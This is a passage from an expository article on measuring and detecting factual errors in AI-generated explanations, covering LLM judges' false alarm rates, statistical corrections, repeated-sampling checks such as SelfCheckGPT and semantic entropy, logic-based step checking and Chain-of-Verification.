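A false alarm rate of 10 percent is realistic, since the best judge in C2-Faith had about that rate on single steps. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms increases the share of correct flags more than catching the last few faults does. In the first column, halving the false alarm rate would increase that share from 32 to 49 percent, while detecting every fault would increase it only to 34 percent.

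F1 also depends on how common faults are. Biskupski and Kleber scored their judges by F1 on 534 items with roughly balanced labels. The judge in the table has an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced set, but 0.47 when 5 percent of claims are faulty. Balanced tests are still useful for comparing judges on the same items.

### Estimating how many claims are really faulty

The share of flagged claims is a poor estimate of the share that are faulty. In the first column of the table, the judge flags 14 percent of claims although only 5 percent are faulty. If D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate:

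share flagged = D × share faulty + F × (1 − share faulty)

Solving for the share of faulty claims gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

share faulty = (share flagged − F) ÷ (D − F)

For the judge in the table, this is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.05. The formula corrects only the total, so someone still has to review the 140 flags to find the 45 correct ones.

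The estimate is unreliable when F comes from few labels. If annotators labelled 200 sound claims and the judge flagged 20 of them, the 95 percent interval for F runs from about 6 to 15 percent. As F rises across that range, the corrected share of faulty claims falls from more than 9 percent to zero. The formula gives a negative share when F is larger than the share of claims the judge flags.

A weak judge makes this worse. If D is 0.40 and F is 0.30, the formula divides by 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the share flagged becomes a ten-point error in the result.

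The correction also fails when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose 5 percent of the claims from each of two models are faulty, but the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of the first model's sound claims and 15 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer explanations. The judge then flags 14 percent of all the first model's claims and about 19 percent of the second's. If we use the judge's error rates on the first model for both, the formula estimates that 5 percent of the first model's claims are faulty and about 11 percent of the second's.

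Correcting both models' scores with the same D and F cannot change their order, because the model with more flags always gets the higher corrected figure. The remedy is to label a sample from each model and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then acted as validators, judging whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of these six sets took about 200 hours. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid.

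Most validators accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught under 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A validator with exactly these rates would be right about 91 percent of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but also wrongly rejected 16 percent of the valid feedback.

As a result, validators usually overrated the models, and their estimates varied widely. People found 92.8 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the validators' estimates ranged from 75.2 to 97.6 percent.

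The Rogan–Gladen formula would be fragile here. With a detection rate of 25 percent and a false alarm rate of 4 percent, it divides by 0.21, which magnifies errors nearly fivefold. Jain and colleagues instead estimated all the rates together, using the same relation written for acceptances:

share accepted = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

Here g is the share of a model's feedback that is valid, v⁺ is the share of valid feedback that a validator accepts, and v⁻ is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. With 14 models and 14 validators, there are 196 observed acceptance shares and 42 unknowns. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the values that human labels establish.

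Without human labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model reduced the error to about that of the best voting rule, 2.8 points. Labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

This last figure looks better than it is. Only six models had labels, and five were used for calibration, so each test covered only the remaining one. The 1.2 points are therefore an average of six errors, while the 2.8 points for voting are the largest error among six models. The models were also so similar that guessing the average of the other five for the remaining model would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average. The regression still beat this guess, but by a much smaller margin than it beat the worst single validator, at 17.6 points.

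The method also assumes that a validator's error rates are the same for every model it judges. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may depend on the type of error or on which model wrote the feedback.

### Why adding judges helps so little

A majority vote of three judges, each wrong on 10 percent of claims, would be wrong on 2.8 percent if their errors were independent and on 10 percent if they all erred on the same claims.

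The 14 validators were much closer to the second case. All of them missed the same 26 percent of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it. If each had independently caught 25 percent, the share missed by all 14 would have been less than 2 percent. A majority vote caught only 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues instead rejected feedback whenever at least four validators called it invalid, but this rule still caught only 31 percent.

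Using different kinds of judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 84 confident errors by a judge called the Decider. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that near-copies don't count as separate opinions. But two accurate judges also agree most of the time, so it is better to compare their mistakes on labelled items. If one judge misses 20 faulty claims, a second judge that catches 15 of them adds much more than one that catches two.

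Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance also recommends running at least two different models as judges and comparing their verdicts. A rise in disagreement can reveal that one judge has changed, but continued agreement doesn't show that either is right. Google also suggests using separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

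### Reducing false alarms at MagicSchool

The LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company that provides AI tools for schools, raised too many flags. Each judge, which the company calls an evaluator, looks for one type of failure in a response, such as a false claim or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.5 million evaluations over six months produced 140,000 flags. A second model re-examined these flags and did not confirm 94 percent of them.

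The team made three kinds of changes to 21 evaluators, in combinations that varied from one to another:

- **Unanimous panels.** The same judge runs up to five times on a response, which counts as flagged only if every run fails it. The panel stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
- **Different judge models.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best for many judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for checks of mathematics and structure.
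- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the evaluator, the judge flags a response only if the failure is unambiguous, only if it dominates the response, or only if the response as a whole shows it, so that one item on a checklist isn't enough.

On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which increased precision from 0.6 to 49 percent.

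The change was meant to reduce flags, but the team also made nine rubrics stricter about particular failures, which may explain the rise in correct flags. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because people checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, while fixed rules had dismissed many of the earlier ones. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new cases could be lower.

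Repeated runs seem to have improved precision less than the rubric changes did. In an early trial on three evaluators, requiring three runs to agree reduced flags by about 40 percent. If the runs' errors had been independent, this requirement would have cut a false alarm rate of 2 percent to 0.0008 percent. Runs of the same model with the same rubric evidently share many errors. Rohlfs and colleagues believe the rubric changes improved precision the most, although they didn't test each change separately.

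To check that the evaluators still caught severe failures, the team wrote a second set of 570 responses with unmistakable faults, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one response, a student has disclosed thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the feedback on the essay doesn't address the disclosure. The final evaluators flagged all 570.

This set is useful for detecting a rubric that has become too lenient. The team rejected one version of the student safety rubric because it passed a response that ignored a student's distress. But catching all 570 cases doesn't mean the evaluators would catch every fault in real use, because the team had removed borderline cases and most of the cases on which people and model judges disagreed. The team also deployed evaluators in the most serious category only if they caught every case. For the evaluator tested on only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible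 with a true detection rate as low as 73.5 percent, even for faults this obvious.

The set also doesn't measure how many moderate failures the softer rubrics now let through. A rule that flags a response only when a fault dominates it would pass the Texas explanation, because the wrong date for the war is one detail among several. MagicSchool didn't apply that rule to its factual accuracy evaluator. Rohlfs and colleagues use their flags to decide which product changes to investigate, and say the unanimous rule would not suit moderation that has to stop harmful content immediately.

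### When the human labels are wrong

A few wrong labels can badly distort a judge's measured error rates when faults are rare. Suppose 5 percent of claims are faulty and annotators mislabel 5 percent of all claims at random. Out of 10,000 claims, they would label 950 as faulty, but only 475 of those would be. A perfect judge would flag only those 475 of the 950, so its measured detection rate would be 50 percent.

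Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for wrong labels in QAGS-C and SummEval, two sets of summaries in the *TRUE* comparison. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each summary for unsupported content. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the benchmark label did not all agree, including all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

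When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. Across both datasets, they sided with Gemini in 26 of the 35 cases where it alone disagreed with the label, but with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of 22 such cases. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7 to 96.2 percent.

The study gives good reason to recheck labels, but its design favoured the models. The reviewers, two of the paper's authors, saw each model's verdict and reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was settled by a majority vote that included the two models' verdicts. Nobody rechecked the cases where both models agreed with the original label, so any errors shared by all three remained.

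A fairer review would hide who gave each verdict and include a random sample of the items everyone agreed on. Reporting the judge's error rates with both the original and the revised labels would show how much the result depends on the review.

Sometimes the label is correct but the judge was checking for something else. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated a particular planted error, while the judge looked for any factual error. People reviewed 25 of the judge's apparent false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the planted one, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. None was a confirmed false alarm, but by the rule of three (an upper limit of roughly 3 divided by the number of cases), up to about 12 percent of such flags could still be false alarms.

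### When to measure again

A judge's error rates can change even if the explanations it checks stay the same. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 percent in one day. The team had to investigate to establish that the responses hadn't become worse.

Adding instructions to a prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had models judge responses against a single rule and against a larger set containing the same rule. The models were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and their inconsistency grew with the number of rules. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 checked a response about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old against only a rule on regulated advice, it found a violation, but it found none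 when it checked the response against the full set. If someone measures a judge's error rates on one criterion and then adds ten more criteria to the prompt, they have to measure the error rates again.

A judge's verdict can change between runs even when the input and settings stay the same. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself across such runs self-reliability. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance also recommends measuring this, and treats large changes between runs as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a judge that passes everything is perfectly stable but catches no errors.

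Netflix uses a judge to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese report on the system, people regrade about 300 of these explanations a week, and the team retunes the judge if its verdicts drift from the human grades. If 5 percent of the explanations were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 faulty ones. That is enough to notice a collapse like the one at MagicSchool. But if the judge went from catching 90 percent of faulty explanations to catching 80 percent, it would miss only one or two more in each sample, so the team would need many weeks of labels to detect the change.

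## Testing for consistency across repeated answers and between steps

A checker who has no source document can repeat a question and compare the model's answers. If the model has reliably learned when the Mexican–American War began, it should keep giving the same year, whereas a guess may change from one answer to the next. Other tests compare each step of a single explanation with the steps before it. All of these tests measure internal consistency, which is easier to check than whether evidence supports the explanation, because it needs no search.

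### SelfCheckGPT

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 a model always picks the likeliest next token, so repeated answers hardly differ. At temperature 1 it follows its own probabilities. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this randomness to look for invented facts. Their most accurate version has four steps:

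1. The model writes its answer at temperature 0.
2. It answers the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the first answer, a language model decides whether each of the 20 new answers supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The average is the sentence's score. A high score suggests that the sentence is invented.

Suppose the first answer dates the war to 1848. Of ten new answers, seven say 1846 and three say 1848. The 1848 claim scores 0.7. If the first answer had said 1846, that claim would have scored 0.3. A new answer that doesn't mention the date doesn't support the claim, so it also counts against it.

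Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had judged 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences inaccurate. The researchers measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all cut-offs. Guessing scores 73 on this set, the best measure based on GPT-3's word probabilities scored 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4. A version that uses an entailment model and needs less computation scored 92.5.

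When Manakul and colleagues compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with new answers, the correlation between the passages' scores and human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores a claim. Semantic entropy scores a question, by how much the answers to it vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

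1. Sample several answers. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

With p as the share of answers in each group, the formula is:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

If seven of ten answers date the war to 1846 and three to 1848, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61. If all ten answers differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten say 1848, it is zero, exactly as if all ten had said 1846, and the error passes unseen. (This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The full version weights them by the model's probabilities and performs about as well.)

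The checker has to ask about the claim instead of repeating the user's question. A model asked ten times whether Texas was part of the United States when the Mexican–American War began may answer "yes" every time, whatever date it would give for the war. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model write questions that each claim would answer, such as "When did the Mexican–American War begin?", and sampled three new answers to each question.

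Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 when Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all now old, gave short answers to five sets of questions. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, and excluded errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception.

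### Errors that models repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that Farquhar and colleagues had excluded. They call an error self-consistent if 15 new answers all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

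Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across repeated answers and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures largely follow from the definition, since self-consistent errors leave no variation to measure. The more informative result is that the models' probabilities for their own words also failed on these errors, with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63.

Training a model to follow instructions may make the problem worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after such training, on 22,267 trivia questions. The trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to these questions, 68.4 percent of the errors recurred with the identical false name. The AUROC of semantic entropy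 was 0.78 on the original models and 0.51 on the trained ones. But the models in Farquhar and colleagues' study were also instruction-trained, so such training doesn't always make semantic entropy ineffective.

Common misconceptions have a similar effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that people often get wrong.

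Current models also repeat errors when they lack a definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause tells the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra had to decide whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. It answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause, and correctly once it saw the definition.

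In the main test, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about the vocabulary of two invented businesses and got 229 wrong. On 93 of those, ten new answers at temperature 1 all repeated the error. A check that looks for disagreement could therefore have caught at most 136 of the 229 errors, or 59 percent. On a subset of 456 questions, disagreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.62 for detecting errors, and 0.56 on common words with a new meaning.

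Supplying the source's definition raised the model's accuracy from 70 to 97 percent. When the model first explained the term from its own knowledge, accuracy rose only to 71 percent, because this step fixed 86 errors but introduced 79. A language model drafted the answer key, and two models that rechecked 20 of these questions both confirmed 18 of the answers.

### Choosing the settings

Studies of repeated sampling mostly draw between 5 and 20 answers. The number matters most when the answers agree. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five samples will miss it 59 percent of the time, ten samples 35 percent and twenty samples 12 percent. Drawing more samples doesn't always improve the scores much, though. With 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

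Lowering the temperature hides disagreement between repeated answers. Suppose a model answers either 1846 or 1848, depending on a single token, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.84 and 0.16, and the expected entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.43 although the model is the same. An entropy threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong at another.

It may not carry over to a different number of samples either. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to make scores comparable. This puts every score between 0 and 1, but a 70:30 split between two answers scores 0.27 with ten samples and 0.20 with twenty.

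The rule for grouping answers can treat compatible answers as different. "The war began in April 1846" entails "The war began in 1846", but not the reverse, so a rule that requires entailment in both directions separates them. If six answers include the month and four give only the year, the entropy is 0.67, higher than for the real conflict between 1846 and 1848. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case in which a model's answers for when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service varied between 1998 and 1 October 1998, and their method wrongly predicted a confabulation. Including the precision the question needs in the grouping model's instructions would avoid some of these false alarms.

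A model's answers can also vary for other reasons when one of them is correct. Fighting began in April 1846 but the United States declared war in May, so if the answers split between the two months, both may be defensible. In the original example, most of the answers give the right year even though the entropy is 0.61. High entropy is a reason to look the date up, but it doesn't show that the model's most common answer is wrong.

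The threshold needs to be set on a labelled sample from the model in use. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with five samples per question. A simple measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.638, but semantic entropy tended to score correct answers as worse than wrong ones. A user who applied a threshold from another paper would have tended to flag correct answers instead of wrong ones.

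The amount of computation grows with the number of claims. Checking the four Texas claims with one question each and ten answers per question takes 40 new answers. If each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group, in both directions, grouping takes from 18 comparisons per claim if all the answers agree to 90 if they all differ. A small entailment model can make those comparisons with little computation, but looking up four dates may take less work and would also catch an error repeated across the answers.

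### Comparing each step with earlier ones

An entailment model can test whether the three-year figure follows from the two dates before it, which repeated sampling can't show. The model takes the question and the earlier steps as input and scores whether they imply or contradict the next step. If the explanation had given the figure as four years, that step would contradict the dates and the check should flag it.

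A checker should require conclusions to follow from earlier steps, but it should test new facts only for contradiction. Nothing before the second Texas claim implies that the annexation happened in 1845, so a rule that every step must follow from earlier ones would flag the first three claims, although two of them are true. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that even when a step passes, that is little evidence of faithful reasoning.

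Long explanations make the comparison harder. Comparing every pair of steps in a 13-step solution takes 78 comparisons, and each could raise a false alarm. Giving the model all the earlier steps at once avoids the pairwise comparisons, but most of that text is irrelevant to the step being checked.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, address this with a graph of premises, which they call PARC:

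1. For each step, a model lists the earlier steps that it directly relies on.
2. A model checks the step's calculation on its own.
3. A model checks whether the step is consistent with its listed premises, without seeing any others.
4. A program follows the links and marks each sound step that rests on a faulty one as an "accumulation error".

In the Texas explanation, the three-year claim depends on the dates of the annexation and the war but not on the date of Texan independence. If another check has shown that 1848 is wrong, the graph shows that the three-year claim is no longer supported, but that the error does not affect the 1836 and 1845 claims.

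Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on a small Llama model's solutions to problems from several mathematics datasets. The table shows the share of steps that each checker classified correctly on competition problems.

| Checker | Wrong final answer: all earlier steps | Wrong final answer: premises only | Right final answer: all earlier steps | Right final answer: premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
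| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 70.1% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 70.9% | 96.2% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 52.2% | 90.6% | 51.0% |

PARC made all three models better at classifying steps in wrong solutions but worse at classifying steps in correct ones, where the mistake is usually to flag a sound step as an error. For the smallest model, the loss on correct solutions was much larger than the gain on wrong ones. If a model overlooks a premise, a sound step can look unsupported, and GPT-4o missed about 10 percent of the premises on these problems.

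Some of the improvement may have other causes. When the model was given all earlier steps for comparison, it classified each step in a single request, while PARC used separate requests for calculation and logic and left accumulation errors to a program. This difference probably helped PARC most with accumulation errors. On school-level problems, GPT-4o recognised 13 percent of these errors with the single request and 45 percent with PARC. The labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they inspected.

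Mukherjee and colleagues also planted errors in correct solutions, and the checkers did better on these than on natural errors. Detection rates from tests with planted errors, such as those for judges on single steps, may therefore overstate how well checkers detect natural errors.

### Translating a step into logic

A solver is a program that can determine whether one formula follows from others. It makes no slips in arithmetic and doesn't respond to confident wording, but someone first has to translate the explanation into formulas. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use a language model for the translation and a solver called Z3 for the logic. For the arithmetic step in the Texas explanation, the formulas could be:

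- annexed = 1845
- war = 1848
- years = war − annexed
- claim to test: years = 3

The solver assumes the opposite of the claim, that years is not 3, and looks for values that satisfy all four statements. No such values exist, so the claim follows.

When a step neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them, VeriCoT has a language model propose premises that the explanation left out, drawn from the question, a supplied document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with what it has already accepted, then checks the step again. A step can fail in three ways: it contradicts something accepted, no suitable premise supports it, or the model can't translate it into a logical formula.

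The solver has now proved that Texas had been American for three years, which is false because the year 1848 is wrong. None of the tests in this group can detect that error on its own. The entailment model and the premise graph both find that three years follows from the two dates, and a model that has learned 1848 will repeat it in every sample. VeriCoT can catch the date if a supplied document gives 1846 or if a judge reviewing the premises rejects it. The correction then comes from the document or the judge's knowledge rather than from the logic.

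Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. They report how often an explanation passed and how often the answer was right when it did. The last column follows from their figures.

| Task | Explanations that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
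| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the puzzles, which come with explicit facts and rules, passing was a good sign that the answer was correct. On biomedical questions it was only weak evidence of this, since the answers were correct almost as often when the explanation failed. Most failures occurred because VeriCoT found no sufficient premise for a step. These figures measure whether answers were correct, so they don't give a detection rate for faulty steps.

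### When the formula doesn't match the sentence

A solver doesn't check whether the formula it receives matches the original sentence. If someone corrects the war date to 1846, the formulas above give 1846 − 1845 = 1, and the solver would prove that Texas had been American for one year. It had been about four months, from December 1845 to April 1846. The logic is right, but the translation into formulas dropped the months. Counting in months instead would give 4.

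An example in *VeriCoT* shows how easily people misread such formulas. Charlie was born in 2005, and one premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver can therefore confirm that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that the step "at most 15" would contradict the premise, but a Charlie aged ten would satisfy both formulas, so the solver would find only that the step doesn't follow. To get a contradiction, the translator would have to add that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

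*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists other common translation mistakes, such as dropping the "for all" from a general rule, inventing a premise, or writing "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, so that a solver treats the two as unrelated. Such mistakes can make a sound step fail or, more dangerously, let a faulty one pass.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as free of errors, and had a model change each step slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a separate model tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

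In one case, an invalid step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. A system called Kimina declared x to be a whole number, although it had correctly made x a real number in the valid version of the same step. No whole number satisfies the equation, and an impossible premise implies any conclusion, so the invalid step became provable.

All four systems built for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, made the most on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training the specialized systems to produce provable statements teaches them to repair errors. The test gives only a lower bound on mistranslation, because the prover sometimes fails and a formula can have the right truth value but the wrong meaning.

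A checker can look for such changes by translating the formula back into words and comparing the result with the original sentence. If the date in the explanation is 1848 and the formula translates back to "the war began in 1846", the translator has corrected the date. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses such round trips to locate the faulty stage of a translation and repair only that stage. A checker can also sample several translations and discard those that fail an equivalence test, but *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula.

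### When agreement is informative

Disagreement between answers is most useful where a model would guess, as with an obscure person's date of birth. A checker can use it to decide which claims to look up first. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because it can come from knowledge, a widespread misconception or a missing definition, and a checker can't tell which by asking again.

Asking a different model sometimes exposes an error that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity while it processed the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the training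 and test questions came from different sets.

Newer models may share more errors. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash gave wrong answers to 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance. Their figure counts any mistake on the same question, even if the two wrong answers differ, so it isn't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A second model is therefore most useful if it comes from another developer and is given a document that the first one lacked.

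Checks between steps are most reliable when the explanation works with numbers or explicit rules, a person has compared the formulas with the sentences, and a separate check has confirmed the premises. For the Texas explanation, confirming the premises means looking up the two dates before subtracting one from the other.

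## Chain-of-Verification: having the model question its own draft

A model that writes "the war began in 1848" in the middle of an explanation may still answer "1846" when someone asks only for the year. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) relies on this difference. The model drafts an answer, writes questions about the draft, answers them, and revises the draft to match those answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave the model no search engine or other tool, so it could check its draft only against what it had learned in training.

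### The four steps

For the Texas question, the procedure runs like this:

1. The model drafts its answer and explanation, including the claim that the war began in 1848.
2. It reads the user's question and the draft, and lists questions that would test the facts, such as "When did the United States annex Texas?" and "When did the Mexican–American War begin?"
3. It answers these questions. If it knows the dates, it writes December 1845 and April 1846.
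4. It reads the draft again together with the new answers, and writes a corrected version.

The same model carries out every step, with a different prompt each time. In the biography experiments, the prompt for the last step introduces the new answers with the words "From another source". This wording encourages the model to treat the answers as outside evidence, but readers shouldn't, because the same model wrote both the draft and the answers.

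Conclusions drawn from a fact need their own verification question. If the model only replaces 1848 with 1846, the explanation still includes the claim that Texas had been American for three years. Asking "How long had Texas been part of the United States when the war began?" could help the model correct that claim too.

### What the model can see while it answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four versions, which differ in how they carry out the third step. The last column shows the total number of model calls, including the one for the draft, when there are four questions.

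| Version | What the model can see while answering | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft and all earlier questions and answers | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions, but not the draft | 4 |
| Factored | One question | 7 |
| Factor+revise | One question; a separate cross-check then compares each answer with the draft | 11 |

In the joint version, the model writes each answer directly after its question, in a text that also contains the draft. When it reaches "When did the Mexican–American War begin?", the words "the war began in 1848" are a few lines above. Models tend to repeat what is already in their prompt, so it may well write 1848 again. In the factored version, the prompt doesn't contain that sentence, so the model can't copy the date from it, though it could still make the same mistake. The two-step version also leaves out the draft, but a wrong answer to one question can still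 influence the next answer.

Factor+revise adds a model call for each answer. The prompt contains the original claim, the question and the new answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The revision keeps what is consistent.

This cross-check can go wrong if the question and the claim concern different events. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft mentions the annexation of Texas in 1845, the verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They write that the cross-check should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are correct. In the Texas explanation, such a flag could lead the model to remove a true claim that the answer depends on.

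### The 2023 results

The main experiments used Llama 65B, which is now several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. One task had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with correct answers from the public database Wikidata. Another had 55 questions made from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The third task was writing biographies, which were scored with an automatic version of FActScore. The table gives the results for the best version of CoVe on each task.

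| Task | Precision | Correct items per answer | Wrong items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (two-step) | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Wikipedia category lists (factored) | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
| Biographies (factor+revise) | 0.559 → 0.714 | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |

The item counts for biographies are approximate. They come from multiplying the FActScore, which rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, by the average number of facts, which fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

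All three kinds of answer became shorter, but brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. On the Wikidata lists, CoVe reduced the number of wrong names by 77 percent and the number of correct ones by 36 percent. Deleting names at random would have left precision unchanged. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, the FActScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7.

Most of the improvement on these tasks still came from removing wrong items, since the number of correct items did not rise on any of them. The revised Wikidata lists averaged 0.38 correct names each, so at least 62 percent of them contained no correct name.

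The fourth task, MultiSpanQA, gives better evidence that CoVe can also correct answers. Its 418 questions each call for several short answers, as in "Who invented the printing press and in what year?" The factored version raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.48, precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting items can't raise recall, so the revised answers must have contained correct items that the drafts lacked.

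The cross-check also improved the biographies. The joint version scored 60.8, the factored version 63.7, and factor+revise, which adds the cross-check, 71.4. The factored version left about 7.5 correct and 4.2 wrong facts per biography, while factor+revise left 8.8 and 3.5, so the extra calls preserved correct facts as well as removing wrong ones.

### Why a direct question can work better

On the Wikidata task, about 17 percent of the names in the drafts were correct. When the model answered a single question about each name, about 70 percent of its answers were correct.

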